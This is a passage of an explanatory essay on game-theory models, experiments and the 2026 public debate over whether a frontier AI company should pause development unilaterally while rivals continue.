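Now A loses 10 by building alone, so it is willing to pause as long as B does. A's choice changes when p exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

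The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". By this formula, he would be right only if the loss from a catastrophe were no greater than the gain from winning. One commenter thought some leaders might see it that way, since superintelligence could let them live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. Others still describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from such a dilemma between the United States and China and finds that they end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most growth.

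If the other developer is certain to build, however, A does better by building in both tables. At the lower risk, A loses 4.5 by building and 14 by pausing. At the higher risk, it loses 18 by building and 26 by pausing. Fear of catastrophe makes a mutual promise to pause easier to keep, but in this model it gives no developer a reason to pause alone.

That conclusion assumes that only the first system matters. The essay's author concedes in a comment that if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, pausing can be the better choice whatever the other side does. Suppose, with the payoffs above, that each system has an independent 20% chance of killing everyone. If both A and B build, the total risk is 36% and A's expected loss is 32.4, compared with 26 if A pauses while B builds. Pausing alone is the better choice once p exceeds about 11%. A worried developer's decision to stop alone therefore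 depends on whether its own system would add to the risk from its rival's or replace it.

### Rivals that never stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states of unequal strength in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on expert surveys. A state that pauses is slower but runs no such risk itself. Depending on the size of the lead and the severity of a catastrophe, both states may pause, both may race, or the outcome may depend on whether they trust each other. In some cases, the leading state pauses while the other keeps racing.

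Their formulas show how much harder it is to pause alone. In a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, each of two evenly matched states will pause beside a pausing rival if it considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. To pause beside a rival that is sure to race, it must consider a catastrophe at least 8.9 times as bad. This threshold for pausing alone drops to about 1.35 for a front-runner whose lead would give it an 88% chance of winning if both states made equal effort.

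In that last case the risk of catastrophe is 15% if both race and about 6% if only the laggard does. This drop is not a strong argument for a partial pause, because the "pausing" front-runner in the formulas only slows down. It can still build superintelligence, and does so first 62% of the time. If it halted completely and the laggard eventually won, the risk would be back at 15%.

#### Populations of developers

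Evolutionary models treat developers as a population in which successful behaviour spreads by imitation rather than calculation. *To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, introduced such a model of an AI race. Developers work through W rounds towards a large prize, B. A safe developer pays a cost c in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

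Developers also earn income during the race. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), two competitors divide an income b in each round in proportion to their speeds. If b = 4, safety precautions cost c = 1 a round, and an unsafe developer moves s = 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, then a safe developer earns 0.6 a round against an unsafe one, which earns 2.4. The final prize is a stronger incentive to be unsafe. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer that is always safe never wins the prize against one that is always unsafe, so it has only its income from the rounds.

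Suppose the prize is far larger than any other payoff, and half the developers are safe and half unsafe. Safe developers then win more per round on average only if the chance of a disaster exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). But a population of safe developers would do better than a population of unsafe ones once that chance exceeds 1 − 1/s. For s = 1.5, these thresholds are 78% and 33%. When the chance of a disaster lies between them, unsafe behaviour spreads by imitation, even though everyone would be better off if all developers were safe.

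Penalties can change this, but *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes how punishing every unsafe developer also suppresses useful innovation where haste does little harm. Punishing only developers that break a voluntary safety commitment avoids most of that damage, but a rogue or unregulated developer that made no commitment would presumably escape punishment.

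In the baseline model, disaster strikes only the unsafe developer. This is the work's main weakness for the present question, because pessimists fear a disaster that kills the careful developer too. The model better describes a company that ruins itself with a faulty product. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) fits a similar evolutionary model to decisions made by real players.

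#### Suspecting that a rival is a fanatic

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models a race between two firms in which one may never stop. As the firms progress, the chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits grows. A firm can stop for good at any time, but its rival notices only after a delay. Each firm also suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that will carry on whatever happens. The danger depends only on the leading firm's progress, so stopping does not prevent a disaster if the rival is a crazy type.

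In their numerical example, racing for ever beside a rival is worth 1.18, stopping beside one that never stops is worth 0.74 and stopping together is worth 10. No firm would stop beside a known fanatic, but stopping together is worth so much that even a small chance of a rational rival can justify stopping. If a firm takes two years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, the firms always race to disaster when each thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is rational. Between 9% and 17%, they may either race or stop together. Above 17%, a firm can do better by stopping first in the hope that the other follows, and the chance that two rational firms race for ever falls as each becomes more confident that the other is rational.

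These thresholds are low because racing in the example is extremely dangerous, leading to disaster after one year on average. (The paper gives no unit of time, so the years are only for illustration.) Better monitoring does not always help either. When each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational, they can stop together if news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to reach its rival. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. Below about seven months, cooperation becomes possible again because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon.

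*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. In this model, a leader sometimes gains by slowing down even if its rival never will. The leader's own system sets the level of danger while it is ahead, so slowing down can provide a safe period until the rival catches up. This benefits the leader only if the risk is high enough. In one example with risk just below that level, slowing down leaves the leader about 1.5% worse off than racing.

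That result resembles Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and it has the same limit, because the danger returns once the lead is gone. Secrecy about new models makes mutual restraint even harder. If firms reveal models a year after building them, and safety advances at half the speed of all-out racing, a firm that cheats can gain a lead worth six months of racing before anyone finds out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators within the companies could shorten this delay.

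### What the equations leave out

In these models, the probability of a catastrophe is an input that the modelers choose or take from surveys, as are the value of winning and the hostility between rivals. The models therefore can't be used to find out how likely a catastrophe is, but they are useful for checking whether a conclusion follows from someone's beliefs. For example, someone who claims that a high risk of extinction makes a lone pause pointless also needs to assume that the risk is close to certain, that all the systems would fail together, or that only the first system matters.

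Most of the models also treat a state or company as a single decision-maker. Roussel et al. point out that a government facing an election may not follow the country's long-term interest, and that a state that has lost the race might still build its own superintelligence. Few of the models include an authority that could find a remaining developer and shut it down, which is what people who want a worldwide pause mainly hope for. Equations also can't show whether real people retaliate, forgive or panic as the players are assumed to.

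The most important omission is probably copying. In these models, a remaining developer generally advances at the same speed whether or not the leaders have stopped. If it learns from the leaders' published methods and released AI models, their pause slows it too. Suppose it is two years behind and would move at half its former speed with nobody to copy. It would then take four years to reach the point where the leaders stopped, instead of two. With a 10% annual chance of a lasting remedy, the chance of getting one in time would rise from 19% to 34%. If the developer had stolen the leaders' latest work before they stopped, the delay would instead be shorter.

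## The 2026 argument over whether a company should stop alone

In the autumn of 2026, people who fear superintelligence argued over whether one company should stop even if its rivals carry on. In *Against SURA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Scott Alexander (2026) argued that it should not. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander himself wants a worldwide pause, but he objects to people who would give up the best fallback for a tiny increase, or none, in the chance of a pause. Several people who replied over the next five weeks are as worried about AI as he is, so they could debate stopping alone without first debating whether AI is dangerous.

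### Plan A and Plan C

Alexander sorts the strategies of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, into two broad plans. Plan A is a worldwide pause, which he hopes would last for decades. People would use the time to work on alignment, develop ways to make humans more intelligent, or strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely.

Plan C is the fallback if nobody can arrange a worldwide pause. It relies on "alignment-pilled" companies, Alexander's term for those that take alignment seriously. If such companies lead the race, they stop together and do alignment research until the nearest company that does not share their concern is about to overtake them. Then they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned. One company might have a six-month lead, or two companies might share a two-month lead.

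The companies would wait until the last moment because they could then use nearly superintelligent AIs to do the research. The earlier calculation assumed that ordinary research has a 10% chance of producing a lasting remedy in any given year, which gives a 5% chance in six months. If AI made the research ten times as fast, six months would equal five years of ordinary research and give a 41% chance, while a two-month lead would give 16%. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that people can trust the work of these AIs, which MIRI doubts. Alexander also calls the plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if there is no worldwide pause.

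Anyone who relies on Plan C accepts the objection's first two premises, that some capable developer will not stop and that it can reach superintelligence without the others. The plan is meant to defeat the third premise by having protection ready first. It also assumes that an aligned superintelligence, once released, could protect people from the careless one that follows.

Plan C includes a pause by careful companies that leaves careless ones free to continue, so Alexander must think partial pauses have some value. He thinks companies should save their pauses for the end.

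By his account, people in AI safety mostly prepared for Plan C until about 2023, because a worldwide pause looked very unlikely. After ChatGPT got the public's attention, people in the field put more effort into Plan A. He thinks they were right to do so but have now gone too far. He says newcomers either have never heard of Plan C or think it is a plot by people who want faster AI.

### How stopping alone could damage the fallback

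Plan C works best if the companies that take alignment seriously are far ahead, have strong alignment teams and actually use their lead to work on alignment when the time comes. SURA, as Alexander defines it, would undermine this. A company that takes alignment seriously would have to stop even if it expected the race to continue without it, and so lose its lead. Its employees would have to resign even if they worked on alignment and thought their company was better than its competitors, leaving the alignment team empty. A country that took the danger seriously would have to ban or heavily restrict AI development even if China carried on, and might hand China the lead.

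The timing of a halt matters as much as the halt itself. If a company with a six-month lead halts today, its rivals catch up in six months, and it has no lead left when superintelligence is close. If it waits and halts near the end, as in Plan C, superintelligence is delayed by roughly the same six months. Alignment researchers have far better tools during those months under Plan C, but an early halt gives governments an earlier warning.

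Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, sets out Alexander's case before he attacks it. According to his summary, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who believes some combination of these claims:

- Alignment is very likely to fail, or at least to fail under the conditions of Plan C.
- Racing to superintelligence under these conditions is wrong in itself, whatever the results.
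- Racing uses up valuable time.
- Resignations help to raise awareness and to bring about a pause.

Mowshowitz also reports that Alexander expects SURA to make even a worldwide pause less likely. One possible reason is that a company with nothing to sell has little political influence. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a mostly critical analysis by the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026), grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

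### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50%, complains that Alexander attacked a weak version of a pause by a single company and acknowledged far into his post that he had done so. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a more limited pause. A leading lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic would announce that it had stopped all frontier training runs and perhaps small-scale capabilities research. It would keep its staff and move them to alignment and products. If its pause did not lead others to pause, it would resume training.

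The lab could define the pause to suit itself, since it knows what each of its teams does and can choose which work to stop without disrupting the rest. A joint pause needs a definition that fits every company. Irving suggests that the lab offer to adapt its definition over time with other companies and countries. Rivals might at first find it hard to tell how much the lab had given up.

This plan answers much of Alexander's complaint. The alignment team grows instead of losing its staff, the company still earns money from its products, and a rival gains at most as much time as the trial lasts. A lab that paused for three months would still have about three months left for Plan C if it started with a six-month lead, but it would fall behind if its lead was only one month.

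Irving does not assume the first premise, since his lab stops partly to find out whether the others would carry on. He would have it resume if they did, which suggests that he accepts the second and third premises. His estimate of 50% implies that one careless system might well cause a catastrophe, but is not certain to.

Irving also argues that a conditional pause isn't necessarily easier to obtain than an unconditional one, despite the game theory argument that any company willing to stop alone should also be willing to stop if its rivals do. To stop alone, managers only have to believe that their own work has become too dangerous, whereas to keep a conditional promise they have to judge whether their rivals have really stopped and how those rivals will respond to the company's next move. The evidence will be ambiguous, and he says companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence.

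Irving's plan only postpones this difficulty. At the end of the trial the lab has to decide whether the others have followed, and a rival that announces a pause but keeps running "small" experiments would leave the lab with the ambiguous evidence he describes. Still, the lab would by then have moved first, which is sometimes the better strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that each suspect the other of being a fanatic. The promise to resume gives a rival that fears the race a reason to join the pause, but a rival that only wants to win can wait until the pause ends.

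Resuming could also rush the last stage before powerful AI. In the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose's contribution to the 2023 debate, one participant suggested that progress may partly return to its old trend after a temporary slowdown, so powerful AI would come later but people would have less time in the critical period just before it.

Others want a company to go much further than Irving does. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers the objection that "someone else will just build it" by considering a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that closes because it has concluded that its product might cause human extinction and that nobody knows how to make it safe. The post argues that policymakers could hardly ignore the closure, since it would show that the company meant what it said.

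Closing down would partly answer Manheim's complaint that nobody would believe a lone halt without assurances, because a company can't easily fake its own closure. But it would damage Plan C more than any other way of stopping alone, because the company would lose its lead, staff and money at once. Irving's pause gives up less and keeps the fallback, so it would convince fewer people that the company is frightened.

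### Whether the two plans compete

Mowshowitz agrees with what he considers Alexander's strongest point, which is that a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that many of the ways things could still go well involve Plan C. So he thinks the first premise is probably true, but he doubts that the two plans conflict as much as Alexander claims.

Mowshowitz argues that many of the disputed actions help both plans, even if they help one more than the other. SURA would wreck Plan C if everybody carried it out in full, but nobody can make everybody do so, so the practical question is what happens if a few more people or companies stop. He finds the answer unclear, though he expects reasonable forms of stopping to help even Plan C on balance and concedes that extreme ones might harm it.

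If every alignment researcher at a careful lab resigned, Plan C would end there. But if one resigns and publicly explains why, the lab loses only a small part of its team, and the publicity may push its managers and competitors to take alignment more seriously, which Plan C also requires. Mowshowitz thinks it is obvious that people who quit major labs and raise the alarm have an effect.

He also accepts that the world should work for Plan A and prepare for Plan C, but not that each person or group has to do both. Campaigners can press for a worldwide pause while researchers inside the labs prepare for its failure. Dividing the work this way is harder for a company, which can't both stop and keep its lead, so Mowshowitz's reply is more convincing for individuals than for Anthropic.

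He also argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He thinks SURA could be right even if all the assumptions on Alexander's list were false, since there may be other reasons for it. He is unsure how likely alignment is to fail under Plan C, but he thinks advancing capabilities uses up time, which bears on the second premise. If rivals learn from the leaders, a careful company that pushes ahead also helps them advance and brings the deadline closer for everyone.

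### Who the good side is

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has counted Alexander among his heroes since he was a teenager, but in *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) calls Plan C the opposite of what Alexander used to stand for. He compares it to a tweet by an American technology entrepreneur that he finds openly domineering and jingoistic. Alexander's tone is thoughtful and careful, but Buterin thinks the two plans are "basically the exact same thing". As he summarizes them, powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it quickly to have time to do what is needed before the bad guys catch up.

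Buterin draws his argument from one of Alexander's own essays of the 2010s, which called reasoned debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one because it works as well for bad people as for good ones. Buterin argues that racing to build AI first is not an asymmetric weapon, because if every developer that believed itself responsible followed Plan C, they would all race. He suspects that in the average conflict both sides have good reason to think they are right.

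He can make this case without denying any of the four premises. It challenges a further assumption, common among opponents of a pause, that the developers who carry on are worse than those who would stop. To a Chinese lab, an American company that follows Plan C is the developer carrying on, and therefore a reason not to stop. Buterin says he has sympathy for labs in China and elsewhere that release open-weight models. He claims only medium confidence in all of this.

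The two plans do differ at the end, when Alexander's companies would stop and spend their lead on alignment. Until then the plans would look much the same from outside, and everyone else would have to take the companies' word that they would stop. Alexander knows this is a weak point, because he lists making sure the companies stop among the things Plan C needs. If outsiders could hold a company to that promise, Buterin's comparison would be much weaker.

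*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply to Buterin on X. Alexander repeats that his first choice is a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take AI alignment most seriously. He accepts that these companies might fail to arrange one, but he rejects the idea that people should then press the better side to surrender by itself. He had shown impatience with the same confusion in an earlier satirical dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, where an opponent keeps mistaking a proposal for China and the United States to pause together for a proposal for the United States to pause alone.

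Alexander then offers four comparisons. He thinks both American political parties are full of bad people who lie, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and would not want their candidates to drop out halfway through a race. He considers war evil, but he would not ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but would not want any country to do so while its enemies keep theirs. He hates Twitter but stays on it because bad people would dominate it if the good ones left. He admits that none of these is a perfect analogy.

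Ben Pace replies with comparisons in which the better side is also building something terrible. In the first, drug cartels arm themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterward. Pace asks whether the government, if it foils the cartels, should reward the citizens' militia or arrest its members as well. In the second, one country races to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, and another country races to do so first. In the last, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's and slightly smarter about safety.

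The best comparisons depend on how dangerous the careful company's own system would be. A party can win an election without killing its voters, and a nuclear arsenal can deter an enemy without being fired. But if the careful company's superintelligence has a substantial chance of killing everyone, it is more like the doomsday device. Pace in effect applies the fourth premise to the responsible developer as well as the careless one.

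But the government in Pace's comparison can arrest both militias. Nobody has that power over every AI developer, and Alexander's advice is for the case where nobody gets it. Ukraine is a better comparison for that case, because there was no police force to stop the war.

### Staying ahead as a defence

Dario Amodei reaches a conclusion similar to Alexander's but is much more confident that careful developers will succeed. He thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He assumes that many developers can build powerful AI, so he accepts the first two premises. He resists the fourth because he counts on well-built AI as a defence.

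Amodei also thinks a careful company improves its competitors by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A company that had shut down would recruit nobody, so it would lose this influence. He insists that this is not a plan to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes a dangerous one.

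CA23 thinks Anthropic is doing roughly that. It thinks the company is racing to the most capable AI it believes it can control, and will then spend its lead on alignment research and finally gamble on a pivotal act. CA23 considers this approach, close to Plan C, deeply flawed, but thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". This complicates the case for staying ahead, because a leader that speeds up its rivals is partly responsible for how soon they become dangerous, and some of its lead only offsets the acceleration it caused.

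The defence also depends on careful builders knowing how to make their AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly. Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be built safely, and he does not add the condition that others stop too. He and SURA's supporters may therefore agree about what a company should do if it thinks alignment is unachievable.

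His position on a worldwide pause seems to have softened. In November he called pausing both infeasible and undesirable. On 6 December he wrote that the chances of China joining a worldwide pause were "very low" but that "we should try", according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). He thought such a pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety, but he still opposed any pause by the American industry alone.

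Amodei considers a worldwide slowdown more realistic. In this scenario, democracies would adopt controls, including security and export measures that hold China back, while China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. If he is right about the Party, China has its own reason for restraint, and the first premise is weaker than opponents of a pause usually assume.

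#### Lifland's order of events

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project answered Amodei with a different sequence. He would pause AI research now, negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if the negotiations failed. Like Irving, he leaves the first premise open and proposes to test it. His willingness to resume suggests that he would take the second and third premises seriously if China refused.

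He and Amodei may disagree less than it seems. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down by up to the length of American companies' lead over China, which Sacks put at six to nine months. A three-month pause for negotiations would fit within that lead. He and Amodei would still disagree about whether to use part of it for diplomacy now or save it for a more dangerous time.

They could also disagree about bargaining. A country that stops first shows that it is serious, but it gives its rival part of what the rival wanted before getting anything in return. Lifland's threat to resume restores some of the lost bargaining power if China believes it.

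#### Decker's trailing firms

Nicholas Decker agrees with Alexander that SURA is ridiculous, but he is far less worried. He opposes a pause because he thinks a lead gives companies time for monitoring and delays, so everyone would take more risks once the trailing firms caught up. Similarly, in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, when a team with a big lead withdraws, the two closely matched teams that remain can end up skimping on safety.

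Decker accepts that other developers would carry on and could catch up. But he sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years, and he expects other AI systems to watch for dangerous ones, so he doubts the third and fourth premises. His three-year estimate also weakens his case against a short trial. By that estimate, a rival that gained a few months during Irving's pause would still be years away from AI that could kill everyone, and the lab that paused would have time to recover.

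### Facts on which the sides divide

Much of the dispute comes down to a comparison that a short formula can express. Let q be the chance of a worldwide pause if no company stops alone, and let d be the amount by which a lone stop raises it. Let A be the chance that people survive if the worldwide pause happens. If it doesn't, let C be their chance when the careful company has kept going and S their chance when it has stopped. Stopping alone is better if

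d × (A − S) > (1 − q) × (C − S).

The left side is what people gain from making a worldwide pause more likely, and the right side is what they lose from damage to Plan C. The table uses invented numbers, with q at 10% and A at 90%.

| Situation | C | S | Rise in the chance of a worldwide pause needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C is fairly good, and the company closes for good | 50% | 30% | 30 points |
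| Plan C is fairly good, and the company resumes if nobody follows | 50% | 45% | 10 points |
| Plan C is nearly hopeless, and the company closes for good | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

In the top row, one company's closure would have to raise the chance of a worldwide pause from 10% to 40%, which is a lot to expect. For a pessimist like Yudkowsky, in the bottom row, a small political effect would be enough to justify stopping. Irving's version falls in between because it puts less at risk. If Mowshowitz is right that reasonable forms of stopping also help Plan C, S is higher than C and the company should stop even if it persuades nobody. Alexander thinks d may be zero or negative, in which case stopping alone cannot be worth any damage to Plan C.

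Plan C depends heavily on the length of the lead. CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month to spend on alignment. At the rate assumed above, a month would give only an 8% chance of a remedy, even if AI made research ten times as fast. A lead that short also weakens the case for a lone pause, which would delay superintelligence by only a few weeks. But it hurts Plan C more, because most supporters of stopping alone care mainly about the effect on governments and other companies.

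The American companies together may have a much longer lead over China than any one of them has over the next. If OpenAI is three weeks behind Anthropic and the best Chinese lab is seven months behind both, Anthropic alone has a three-week lead to use, while the two together have about seven months. So Alexander's second choice, a pause among the most careful companies, could be worth far more than one company pausing or following Plan C alone. It would be worth much less if one of the leading American companies refused to join.

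It is also unclear whether the companies would keep their promise to stop at the end, when their AI would be more valuable than ever and their rivals perhaps weeks behind. Irving's trial would provide some evidence, because a lab that is unwilling to pause for a few months in 2026, with less at stake, is unlikely to do so when it is close to building superintelligence.

The size of d is the hardest to estimate from argument alone. Amodei's experience with recruits suggests that competitors copy a responsible practice when they lose staff over it. But halting research is a far greater sacrifice for a company than adopting a safety practice, and a rival might respond to a halt by hiring the people who wanted to keep building.

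## Experiments on cooperation when some people will not cooperate

How much a unilateral pause would influence other developers depends on how people respond to each other's restraint. Economists have studied this in laboratory experiments for decades, usually by letting each member of a group either keep some money or give it up for everyone's benefit. Those who give resemble developers that pause, and the rest resemble developers that continue.

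### A loss that everyone shares

In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues designed a game about climate change that resembles the problem of a pause. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that reuses the game, describes the rules. Six people each received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they risked losing that money too. Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk.

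| Risk of losing the money if the group fails | Kept by a player who pays a fair share, if the group succeeds | Kept on average by a player who pays nothing, if the group fails | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |

The groups that failed at 10% risk acted reasonably, because reaching the target cost more than the loss they could expect from missing it. Developers who think the risk from AI is low are in the same position and have little reason to pause, whatever the others do. At 90% risk, everyone had a strong reason to cooperate, but half the groups still failed.

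If one person refused to pay, the other five could still reach the target by paying €24 each, and at 90% risk they would be much better off than if the group failed. If two refused, the other four could pay €30 each and keep €10. A pause resembles this game if extra effort by some can make up for too little by others, for instance if the paused labs do alignment research that also protects people from the remaining developers. But if one misaligned superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, extra restraint by the other labs can't make up for the one that builds it, and real-world cooperation would be harder than it was for Milinski's students.

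*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar game in which players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen. Talking had no effect on the committed free riders, but it made the cooperative players less likely to give up when their group fell behind. By analogy, talks between worried labs might keep them from abandoning a joint pause, but would not bring in a developer that is determined to race.

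### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when players don't know. In the experiment, 400 students in Magdeburg played in groups of ten, and each could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

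When the players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Half of these groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, but this uncertainty made no difference. For the other 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel picked the number after everyone had contributed. All 20 suffered the loss. Sixteen had contributed so little that the loss was certain, and the other four had only reduced its probability to between 80% and 93%. On average, the 20 groups had proposed about 167 chips and pledged about 157, but they contributed fewer than 80.

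The payoffs explain the difference. If nine players contribute 15 chips each and the threshold is 150, the tenth player can avoid losing €15 by spending €6 on 15 chips. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip beyond the first hundred lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to its buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays each player. A player who spends €1 on a chip therefore gets back only €0.20, although the group as a whole gets €2.

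AI developers are in much the same position as the groups that failed, because nobody knows which system will be the dangerous one. Any particular model may add only a little to the danger, so its developer can expect to profit from it while everyone shares the risk. If everyone knew that the next model trained with ten times as much compute would kill everybody, no developer would gain by training it, and a pause just short of that point would need little enforcement. The uncertainty is also a problem for Alexander's Plan C, in which careful companies have to recognise the last safe moment to stop. The students knew the range in which the threshold lay, but AI researchers disagree even about that.

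In a follow-up experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that groups would succeed if their uncertainty about the threshold was below a certain level and fail if it was above it. The students behaved as predicted. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, the dividing line is a range of about 16 chips, where each chip contributed reduces the expected loss by as much as the chip is worth. Better tests of which AI capabilities are dangerous could therefore make a pause easier to agree on, but a modest improvement might change nothing if developers were still too unsure of the threshold. Warnings are still useful in the meantime, since according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, players cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than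 when they face none.

Two of the 20 groups that knew the threshold failed, each because one person contributed far less than they had pledged. The rest of the 200 people in these groups broadly kept their word. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest penalizing countries that stay outside an agreement, for example by restricting trade with them, so that joining is in a country's interest as long as enough others join.

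### How many people follow a good example

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured directly how one person's giving depends on what others give. They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A token put into a common project returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the group gained but the giver lost. Each student filled in a table with how much they would give for each average amount the other three might give. The researchers then chose one student at random from each group. The other three each gave a fixed amount, and the chosen student gave what their table listed for the average of those amounts.

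Half of the students were "conditional cooperators", who gave more when the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing, no matter what the others gave. Another 14% roughly matched the others up to ten tokens, but gave less and less as the others went above that, perhaps because the others were already giving plenty.

If AI companies resembled these students, a random group of five would include at least one free rider about 83% of the time, so the objection's first premise, that some capable developer will not stop, would usually be true. But a developer that paused first would have a good chance of influencing some of the others.

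However, only four students matched the others exactly, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the average they were responding to. Fischbacher and his colleagues think this explains why cooperation declines in almost all experiments with repeated rounds. If everyone tries to give slightly less than the others, even a group made up mostly of cooperators ends up giving little. Rival labs might likewise answer a six-month halt with a four-month one, and the first lab might then shorten its next halt.

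A lone example also has less effect when people look at the average. If one member gives all 20 tokens and two give nothing, the average is just under seven, so even a student who matches it gives only seven. A leader does better if the others look only at what the leader gives. Each token the leader gives then costs them 0.6 after their own return, and each token a follower adds gives the leader 0.4 back. The leader breaks even if the three followers together add 1.5 tokens for each one the leader gives, which would happen on average if half of them matched the leader and the rest gave nothing. The leader could therefore lose very little by going first, provided the followers are as cooperative as the students were.

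The students earned about $21 each and had no shareholders or voters to answer to. Experiments like these can show that a particular set of incentives makes cooperation hard and that some people refuse to cooperate even when others do, but they can't show what share of AI companies or governments would refuse. Managers who want to stop may answer to investors who don't, while states can spy on each other and punish cheating in ways that students cannot. In the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski says his game gets the basic interaction at climate summits right, even though the real situation is much more complex. That claim is weaker for AI because his players all knew the odds of disaster and had no reason to doubt them, whereas some of the people who would have to agree to a pause think the disaster is imaginary.

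### A race between two players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which people competed in a race instead of contributing to a fund. The analysis covers 338 people, recruited online, who played in pairs as the heads of rival technology companies. As in the evolutionary models of an AI race, unsafe development was 1.5 times as fast as safe development and paid more in each round. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front won 100 units, worth £2, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. A winner who had chosen it in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game.

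From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Yet at a maximum risk of 90%, two players who were always safe would earn 59 units each over an average game of nine rounds, while a player who was always unsafe against a safe rival could expect only 12.

The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that those who liked risky gambles would take more risks in the race. They found neither. They then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of an unsafe choice more than doubled if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. This also means people were more likely to be safe after a rival's safe move, as supporters of a lone pause would hope. But when the researchers allowed for differences between pairs in a second analysis, the link was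 weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start, which would explain part of the pattern.

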